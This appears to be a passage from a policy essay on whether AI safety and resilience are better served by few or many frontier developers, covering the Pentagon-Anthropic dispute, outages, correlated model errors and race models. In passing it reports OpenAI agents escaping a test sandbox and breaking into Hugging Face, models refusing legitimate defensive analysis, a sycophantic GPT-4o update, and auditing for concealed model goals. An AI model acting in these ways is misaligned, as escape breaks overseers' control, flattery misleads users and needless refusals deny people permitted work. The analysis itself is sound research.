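Rivals may also be unable to act if they share a supplier or, as Anthropic does, rent computing power from a competitor. Someone who controlled a large cloud company could cut off several developers during a crisis, when others needed them to resist. A government that could command every developer would not need a willing partner, and developers could no longer be assumed to act independently.

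### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tried to make a frontier developer drop its limits on military use. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

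On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

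Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the courts applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person" and requires no hostile intent.

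The appeals court majority in Washington thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

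By late November, the Pentagon could remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but Lin's injunction still blocked the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

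This dispute shows what happens when one developer refuses and others are available, though it was not an attempted coup. An elected government wanted to use a product for purposes it described as lawful, and it argued its case in court. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. The closer those vendors' models were to Claude, the less Anthropic's refusal would hinder the Pentagon. In January, he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so every developer selling to the Pentagon would face the same demand.

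Competition did not, however, lead every rival to offer unrestricted use. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. This is OpenAI's own account, and how much the second limit rules out depends on what counts as "directing" a weapon. Still, it suggests that the Pentagon's other suppliers were less compliant than Hegseth implied.

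Private customers made it easier for Anthropic to refuse. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter on average, while Anthropic's revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A state-run project would have had no such income, and its managers might never have made their objection public. Hegseth's wider ban was much more dangerous, because many of Anthropic's customers also work for the Pentagon. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

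Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting it, acting in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But it took a judge to stop the wider ban. Having several developers gave Anthropic room to refuse, but it could not have protected the company from the government without independent courts.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may decline the military's business but objects to its keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". His objection has force because Amodei is unelected, and a developer that could overrule the army would itself be a dangerous concentration of power. But Anthropic's restrictions on use were only contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see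 how the Pentagon used its models. Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract, but it could not have stopped the Pentagon from secretly misusing the models it already had.

In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic warns that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If other developers conclude the same, more of them will be willing to comply next time, and having many developers will offer less protection against a seizure of power than it appears to.

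### Checks within developers and governments

Internal checks can work even if there is only one developer. Auditors can look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's training data and internal workings as well as its answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. Governments should therefore give auditors access to the training process. Nobody knows whether the same methods would find a loyalty that a skilled insider had designed to survive an audit.

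Having several developers makes such audits easier to trust, because experts have somewhere else to work. If one project employed nearly everyone who understood frontier models, auditors would depend on it for their careers.

Another check is to give legislators and judges AI as good as the executive branch uses, so that they can examine the executive's plans and notice when it misleads them. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer its government models to all three branches. But the agreement was with the General Services Administration, an executive agency, and six months later the president told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Congress and the courts would have more secure access if they signed and paid for their own contracts, preferably with different developers.

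Rules on who may instruct a model are the most direct protection against an AI workforce loyal to one leader. For example, a military system could refuse clearly unlawful orders, keep a record that officials cannot erase, and accept changes to its standing instructions only if two people from different institutions approve them. An unauthorised change like the one xAI blamed for Grok's "white genocide" claims could be catastrophic in a system that controlled weapons.

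Requiring approval from several developers makes it harder to seize power, whereas adding developers who could each provide enough help alone makes it easier. Suppose each of two developers independently has a 10% chance of agreeing to help a usurper. The chance of finding help is 19% if the usurper needs only one of them, and 1% if the usurper needs both. A government could therefore require models from two independent developers to check an order before an automated weapon acts on it. However, both models might make the same mistake, and a delay could lead to deaths in battle.

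The ruling in Washington makes such safeguards harder to introduce, because the court accepted that restrictions trained into a model can be a reason to exclude its developer. A law specifying which orders military AI must refuse would remove much of that difficulty. It would also answer Thayer's objection, since elected legislators would set the limits instead of a company. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

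Internal checks and limits on concentration fail in different circumstances. A leader who controls the auditors can weaken the audits, but can't as easily take away a rival developer's knowledge. Strict rules on instructions might prevent a government from running a loyal AI workforce on its own computers, which a rival developer can do little about. The risk of a seizure of power is therefore a good reason to oppose a single national project and to keep at least two or three independently controlled developers close to the frontier. A fourth or fifth developer that lagged far behind would add little, and it might be the easiest to recruit.

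## What happens when many users depend on the same few models?

Dependence on a few developers can do harm even if nobody abuses it. A data centre failure may take a model offline, a faulty update may cause a model to give every user the same bad advice, or a government may order a developer to withdraw a model. People notice an outage within minutes, but an error can spread for weeks before anyone finds it, and a withdrawal lasts as long as the government or developer wants. A second supplier is the usual protection, but how well it works depends on what went wrong.

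### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. According to Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, Anthropic began investigating errors in Claude at 9:26 New York time, Grok's problems began at 9:30, and OpenAI opened an incident at 10:43. ChatGPT alone drew more than 340,000 reports on an outage-tracking site, its highest number in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

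Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI traced Grok's failure to its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic is presumably one of them, since Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports that it rents about 325,000 chips in Memphis. Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem. Claude and Grok first showed signs of trouble four minutes apart, which would fit a shared cause, but neither company has confirmed one. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began more than an hour later, so its failure may have been unrelated.

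Tauschek suggests that outages may also be linked because, when one service fails, people and programs switch to others or keep repeating their requests, which can overload a service that was working. The coding tool Cursor also failed, even though it could use several developers' models, and its maker blamed the problems at Grok and Claude.

Suppliers can also share a weakness that their customers don't know about. In June 2025 Google Cloud copied a policy with blank fields to its data centres worldwide within seconds, and the software that read it crashed everywhere, according to the incident report quoted in Willison (2025). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, then lost several services because part of its storage depended on a supplier that failed in the same incident. A customer of both companies might have thought its two suppliers were independent.

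A large supplier may still be more reliable than a small one. Median daily problem reports about OpenAI's services fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, while usage grew, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Concentration may therefore lead to fewer outages, with each affecting more people.

### When a government or developer withdraws a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards,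 and said the demonstration it saw had found only minor software flaws that were already known.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and that Anthropic announced Fable's return on 30 June. Most users probably lost little, because Fable had been available for only three days and Anthropic moved new sessions to older models such as Opus 4.8. But programs that called Fable directly stopped working until someone changed them. A withdrawal after a year of use would have been much more disruptive.

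OpenAI's models remained available, so a second developer was a useful backup. But Anthropic argued that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if it were applied to every developer. A second American developer offers less protection when the American government objects to something that all the leading models can do.

A model can also be unavailable for one kind of work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands they needed to read. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai,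 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

Reports that Claude refused to help are mostly right, though it may not have refused all of the work. Hugging Face did not name the commercial models at first, but its later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

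Another American developer's model might not have helped, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also had protections against cyber work, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. GLM-5.2 was useful because Hugging Face could run it without anyone's permission. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards, and advised others to have a tested model ready on their own computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users wider access. Such programmes would solve much of the problem if defenders could join before an attack.

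### Monoculture

A single disease can destroy a monoculture, a large area planted with one crop. In 2003 the security specialist Dan Geer and six co-authors applied this idea to software in *CyberInsecurity*. Nearly all desktop computers ran Microsoft Windows, so an attacker who found one flaw could reach most of them. *CyberInsecurity* proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry. The report's publisher was a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors, so its argument should be checked, though not dismissed for that reason.

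Their proposal would limit how much damage one flaw could do, but variety protects an industry as a whole better than it protects each organisation. An organisation that uses two systems has two sets of flaws to repair, and an attacker, who needs only one flaw, may find a way in more easily.

A monoculture of AI models can do harm without an attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model so eager to please that it encouraged users' anger and rash decisions, and OpenAI began reversing it three days later. Automated tests and a small user trial had gone well, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Flattery on this scale was easy to notice. If a model gave everyone the same outdated tax advice, the error could be harder to detect because users who compared answers would find that they agreed.

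In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that when employers choose from the same applicants, a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. In an invented example of how this can happen, two employers each hire one of three applicants, two of them good and one bad. A shared algorithm ranks the bad applicant first 5% of the time and second 20% of the time. If both employers follow it, one of them hires the bad applicant 25% of the time, because the second employer takes the next applicant on the same list.

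Now suppose that each employer has its own assessor, who ranks the bad applicant first 6% of the time and second 22% of the time, and puts the two good applicants in random order. The first employer hires the bad applicant 6% of the time. Otherwise the second employer chooses between the bad applicant and one good one, and gets it wrong 17% of the time. The chance that one of them hires the bad applicant is:

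0.06 + 0.94 × 0.17 ≈ 0.22

Each assessor is less accurate, but together they make fewer bad hires because the second can correct a mistake in the first one's ranking.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different developers provide this kind of variety. They first examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, rather than the one third expected if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

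In the first set, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies. Agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The models customers are most likely to choose may therefore be the ones that make the most similar mistakes.

Some of this agreement has a harmless explanation. Accurate models get the easier questions right, and each question they miss may have a single tempting wrong answer. The answer key can also be wrong. The first set came from a popular test called MMLU, and Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. Two models that both answer such a question correctly may be counted as making the same mistake. The study also measured whether two models give the same wrong answer when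 both fail, not how often both fail.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with 20 models, 60 real CVs and 30 job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants whom its model rated highest. If 20 employers each chose a quarter independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all used the same model, 75% would get none. With 20 different models, the figure was about 20%. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion, but far more applicants were still excluded than under random choice. Some of them may have been unsuitable.

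In the hiring simulation, which used models from 2024, a single shared model gave employers the worst results of the AI methods tested when each could hire only one person, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. But employers that used the newest models from five companies did better than those using a random mix, even though the newest models' ratings were more alike. Accuracy can matter more than variety, so a rule that made customers use a weaker model for diversity could give them worse results. Models released since the simulation may be more or less alike.

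### What a second or fourth model is worth

Suppose a user can switch among n models, each of which fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, all n models fail together with probability 0.05ⁿ, which is about 6 in a million for four models.

Now suppose that a share β of each model's failures comes from a cause that affects all of them, such as a cloud outage. With p as the chance that one model fails, the chance that all fail is approximately:

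βp + [(1 − β) × p]ⁿ

The table uses 5% for p and a tenth for β.

| Models | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

With four models, the shared cause makes a complete failure about 800 times as likely. The user would be without any model for about 44 hours a year instead of three minutes. The second model still helps a lot, but the fourth adds almost nothing. Reducing the share of failures with a common cause from 10% to 5% would halve the risk, which no number of additional models could do.

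These figures are illustrative, and nobody has published a good estimate of β for frontier developers. β also differs by type of failure. Two developers with separate data centres might rarely have outages at the same time, but their models might still misread the same kind of medical scan.

The calculation also assumes that users can switch. If four developers each serve a quarter of a country and nobody switches, the average user loses service just as often as with one developer. If failures are independent, some part of the country will be without service about 19% of the time instead of 5%, but the whole country will almost never lose service at once. This is better if the damage from an outage grows faster than the number of people affected. For example, a hospital that loses its scheduling system can send patients to other hospitals unless they have lost the same system.

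### Banks and financial markets

Financial supervisors have studied these risks closely because trouble at one bank can spread quickly to others. In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, warned about banks' dependence on a few outside suppliers and about models that could lead many traders to act alike. In October 2025 the Board reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks. They had difficulty judging, for example, which AI services a bank could not do without.

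The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2024, and 75% said they used AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17% two years earlier. The three most common cloud suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, and the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of the model providers. Only 2% of uses made decisions entirely without people, so someone could still have caught most errors. The share of fully automated uses has probably risen since, as AI agents have become more capable.

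Similar models could make markets less stable even if each model gives reasonable advice. Suppose 100 funds own the same bond, and each has a 10% chance of deciding to sell on any day. If they decide independently, about ten sell on a typical day and very rarely more than 20. If they all follow the same model, all 100 sell on about one day in ten and none sell on the other days. The average number of sellers per day is the same, but few markets would have enough buyers for all 100 at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that widespread use of similar models could lead firms to take similar positions and behave alike under stress.

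A supplier can also become so important that a government will not let it fail. The European Central Bank warned in 2024 that concentration among AI suppliers could create this problem. If lenders expect a rescue, they charge the supplier less interest than its risks justify, which helps it grow and makes a rescue even more likely. The question is a practical one for OpenAI, which loses money and depends on investors to keep operating. But a government can protect the service without protecting the shareholders, for instance by paying an administrator to keep the models running until customers have switched suppliers.

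Having more developers makes it easier to let one fail, provided the others stay healthy. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer showed in 2007 that a regulator willing to close one failing bank may still rescue several that fail together, a problem they called "too many to fail". The expectation of a joint rescue can encourage banks to take the same risks. Frontier developers depend on many of the same investors and chip suppliers, so a financial crash could put several of them in trouble at once.

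### Foreign and upstream suppliers

The suspension of Fable 5 affected customers in countries that had no say in the decision. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it raised the issue of technological sovereignty and pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Using both OpenAI and Anthropic does little to reduce a country's dependence on the American government. An open-weight model that the country has already downloaded reduces that dependence more, because a foreign government cannot switch off the copy. But if the model is Chinese, it may have flaws or political leanings, and the country would still have to test it.

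Running such a model takes chips, so its users still depend on a few suppliers. Single companies such as TSMC and ASML dominate whole steps in chip production. Akimitsu argues that the main danger from such suppliers is losing the input rather than paying more for it. If an input makes up 1% of the cost of a data centre, doubling its price raises the total cost by only 1%, but if nothing can replace that input, losing it stops construction. Akimitsu cites research on natural disasters which found that damage to a supplier hurts its customers most when its product is specialised and hard to replace.

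Losing a chip supplier would be less sudden than a cloud outage because data centres already have their chips. Existing models could keep running for years, although developers would find it harder to train larger ones and replace broken equipment. Companies and governments would have some time to adapt. But new chip factories take years to build, so stockpiles and alternative suppliers have to exist before a crisis.

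China refines nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, but gallium is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores. Akimitsu concludes that refining is concentrated because of where countries have built refineries, which public investment can change. Competition authorities can do little about this because the suppliers are abroad or under state control. Narechania and Sitaraman support industrial policy for semiconductors, particularly where it serves resilience and national security. They also argue that open-weight models do not reduce concentration in chips and cloud computing. Adding another frontier developer that buys the same chips would not reduce the risk from this concentration.

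### Backup plans instead of more developers

If a second supplier provides most of the benefit, customers may be able to protect themselves without a change in the number of developers. Netflix stayed online during a large Amazon cloud failure in 2017 because its engineers had designed the service to keep working when components broke. Tauschek recommends that companies test a backup model on their real work, keep a contract and credentials ready, and save unfinished tasks somewhere that does not depend on the main supplier. They should also trace the cloud, network and login services behind each model before treating two models as independent. These precautions cost far less than training another frontier model, and a company can begin them immediately.

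But customers who each have a backup contract may all have it with the same developer. If n developers share the market equally and any one of them may fail, the others can serve everyone only if the industry's total capacity is at least:

Demand × n/(n − 1)

To cover for one developer's failure, two developers need a total of twice the capacity that customers normally use, three need 1.5 times as much, and five need 1.25 times. More developers therefore make backups cheaper, although each additional one saves less. Given the shortage of AI chips in 2026, two developers would be unlikely to leave half their computers idle, so many backup contracts might fail when customers needed them. A merger that reduced three developers to two could therefore make backups less reliable even if outages became no more frequent.

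Portability, the ability to move data and instructions between models, helps when a model goes down or is withdrawn. It helps much less with shared errors, because the new model may make the same mistakes. A second model can help check the first one's answers, but Kim and colleagues found that when one model judges another, it often accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. For important decisions, a human expert or the original records provide a more independent check than a third model.

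A bank has too little reason to pay for protection against losing a supplier, since part of the damage from the bank's failure falls on other banks and their customers. Supervisors can correct this by requiring banks to rehearse such a loss, and some financial regulators can already inspect critical technology suppliers directly. But an inspector who finds that ten banks rely on the same data centre cannot move them to another one if none exists.

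Backups and supervision should therefore come first, because they address most outages at low cost and do not require a government to decide how many developers there should be. Backups depend on at least two suppliers with separate infrastructure and spare capacity, and on open-weight models that users can run themselves. Both are worth protecting through merger control or public investment. Resilience alone gives little reason to support a fifth developer that rents the same data centres, trains its model in the same way and answers to the same government as the other four.

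## Do more developers make AI development safer or more dangerous?

Safety is the one consideration that may count against having many developers, because adding one can make the others less careful. A company that tests a model for three more months might find a dangerous flaw, but it might also lose customers to a rival that did not wait. More developers also mean more projects in which something can go wrong. But rivals can find flaws in each other's models, try different safety methods, and give regulators other developers to compare.

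The worst accidents people fear from advanced AI have never happened, so researchers have mostly studied this question with game theory. Their results differ on whether a third or fourth developer adds danger, mainly because they make different assumptions about what a developer loses by being careless.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

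score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins, and only its AI matters. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

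Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. With more rivals, each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, so it loses less by cutting them, while the gain from cutting them stays the same.

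If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 reduces that chance to zero. In this version, the size of the capability lead matters more directly than the number of teams, although more teams usually mean a smaller lead.

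The table applies the paper's formulas with e set to 0.5. When μ is 1, skipping precautions can make up for a complete lack of skill. When μ is 5, skill matters much more.

| What each team knows | μ | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% | 82% |
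| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 5 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 10% | 14% | 22% | 38% |

The rule that more teams mean more danger has two exceptions. If skill matters enough and nobody knows who is ahead, every team chooses complete safety, which holds for up to ten teams in this example. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams are careful. Adding teams lowers the risk at first because a weak team becomes less likely to win. With ten teams, the risk has risen again because even fairly strong teams start to cut precautions.

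Frontier developers probably know only part of what their rivals' models can do, since developers publish test results but keep some models secret. It is harder to judge how much a developer can gain by skipping precautions. The gain may be small if safety work also makes a model more useful, or large if the main precaution is waiting.

Reducing the number of teams is not the only way to lower the risk in this model. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by each firm to give away a share τ of any enormous profits from AI. Losing then matters less, which has the same effect as reducing enmity to:

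e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ × d)

Here d measures how little the firms value the causes that receive the money. If d is 0.2 and e is 0.5, giving away half lowers effective enmity to 0.28. With five teams that know each other's capabilities and μ at 1, the risk then falls from 67% to 49%. Removing two teams instead would reduce it only to 53%. But the promise has to be credible, and a company that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to break it.

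### When companies race towards something they fear

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The paper uses this result to explain how some heads of AI companies can sincerely warn that their technology could be catastrophic and still spend billions on developing it.

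An invented example shows why a company might race to build AGI even when it expects to lose by doing so. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, every company loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and any company's AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. Building it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, so a company alone in the market would stop. But if a rival will build it anyway, a company can expect −200 if it stays out and −160 if it joins the race with a 50% chance of winning. Dziuda says companies would still race "because other firms are racing", in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

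In this model, extra resources, such as more chips for every firm, always speed up the arrival of AGI. When there are few firms, these resources also make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on precautions, but when there are many firms, they make it more dangerous. A government that restricted computing power in a concentrated market could therefore increase the risk. The paper finds that consolidation improves welfare in some environments, but adding a public developer that puts safety first can improve it too. Such a developer offers a safer path to AGI and, UChicago Harris explains, encourages private rivals to be more careful. The effect of adding a developer therefore depends on what kind of developer it is, even in a model that favours fewer firms.

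The result about fragmentation assumes a fixed pool of resources. That assumption holds when a newcomer rents chips that an existing developer would otherwise have used, but not when it brings its own money and builds its own data centres.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion by himself. In this model each developer chooses how few restrictions to place on its AI. Fewer restrictions make the AI a stronger competitor, but somewhere there is an unknown threshold beyond which it causes a catastrophe for everyone. Only the least careful developer's choice determines whether anyone crosses it. The pressure on the keenest developer to loosen its restrictions is proportional to:

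(n − 1) × v/[n × (n + v)]

Here v is how much that developer values winning, on a scale where the catastrophe is a loss of 1. With a single developer, the pressure is zero. If v is very small, the pressure is highest with two developers and about a third lower with five, because a slightly stronger AI is less likely to change who wins in a larger field.

Two developers are the worst case only if v is at most 1, which means winning is worth no more than avoiding the catastrophe. If v is 10, the pressure peaks with four developers. A company's leaders might value winning that highly if they think of the catastrophe as bankruptcy, but they are unlikely to if they think of it as human extinction.

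The two accounts differ mainly in whether a team's carelessness matters if it loses. In *Racing to the Precipice* it does not, so a team with many rivals risks little by cutting precautions. In Polborn's model, carelessness can destroy everyone whoever wins, so having more rivals does not reduce the risk of cutting precautions in the same way. Extra developers can still add danger in Polborn's model, because the most reckless one sets the risk for all, and a larger group is more likely to include someone very reckless. A newcomer more careful than everyone already racing leaves v unchanged and only raises n, which lowers the pressure if v is below 1 and at least two developers are already racing.

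### How much time racing might cost

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster developers might go when competing than under a common rule. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe along the way. If a common rule set the same research effort for all three, at the level that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance of a catastrophe would be 6%.

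In the model, a month of delay helps because safety researchers keep learning, so each more capable model arrives when they know more about controlling it. A developer slows down until one more month would cut the total hazard (the accumulated risk) by no more than:

n × r + κ × (n − 1) × w

Here r is the monthly rate at which later profits lose value, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the market, and w is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and w at one half, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Under a rule common to all three, the threshold is 0.25%, so the industry accepts far more delay.

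Two forces raise the threshold. Each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Each also takes customers from the others by arriving first, although the industry as a whole gains nothing. Removing this contest would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%.

| Arrangement | Share of computing power spent on research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
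|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three developers, speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

With one developer, the formula gives the same threshold as a common rule. So in this model a monopoly would be much safer than two competitors, but only as safe as three competitors under a binding rule.

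These numbers are illustrative, and some are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then chose κ to produce that share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule still lowers it, to 3.8%, but much less is at stake. If safety researchers learned nothing useful in the extra time, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow development.

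The table also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. If each developer instead adds its own hazard, having more developers does not necessarily make each one race harder. Total risk still rises with the number of developers in every case Gan calculated, from one to five, because there are more projects.

If every developer published all its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would have to consider the whole danger of its research because that research would speed up everyone. Developers would then choose the same pace as they would under a rule that applied to all of them. Companies that release open-weight models today fall far short of this, because they usually publish a model's parameters months after training it and keep much of their research private. What they do publish also helps foreign rivals.

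The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, does not slow the race in this model. It requires safety controls and audits but leaves each developer free to choose its speed. If the audits led every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the developers would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would cut the risk to 4%. Audits may still be worthwhile, since a 21-percentage-point fall would be a large improvement.

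### When rivals can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two firms could stop without enforcement because each can see what the other does.

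In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each advance raises a firm's profits and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. If another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 2% and carry a 1% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it would rather stop if its rival stops too. If each firm immediately sees whether the other has stopped, both stop by that point, because each knows that the other will follow. They note that the argument extends to more than two firms.

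Competing firms may keep developing AI until disaster strikes if they learn of each other's decisions too late. A firm that stops may lose so much ground before its rival responds that neither is willing to stop first. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is irrational and will never stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. More developers probably make these problems worse in practice, since each has to watch and trust more rivals, and one untrustworthy company can be enough to keep the rest going.

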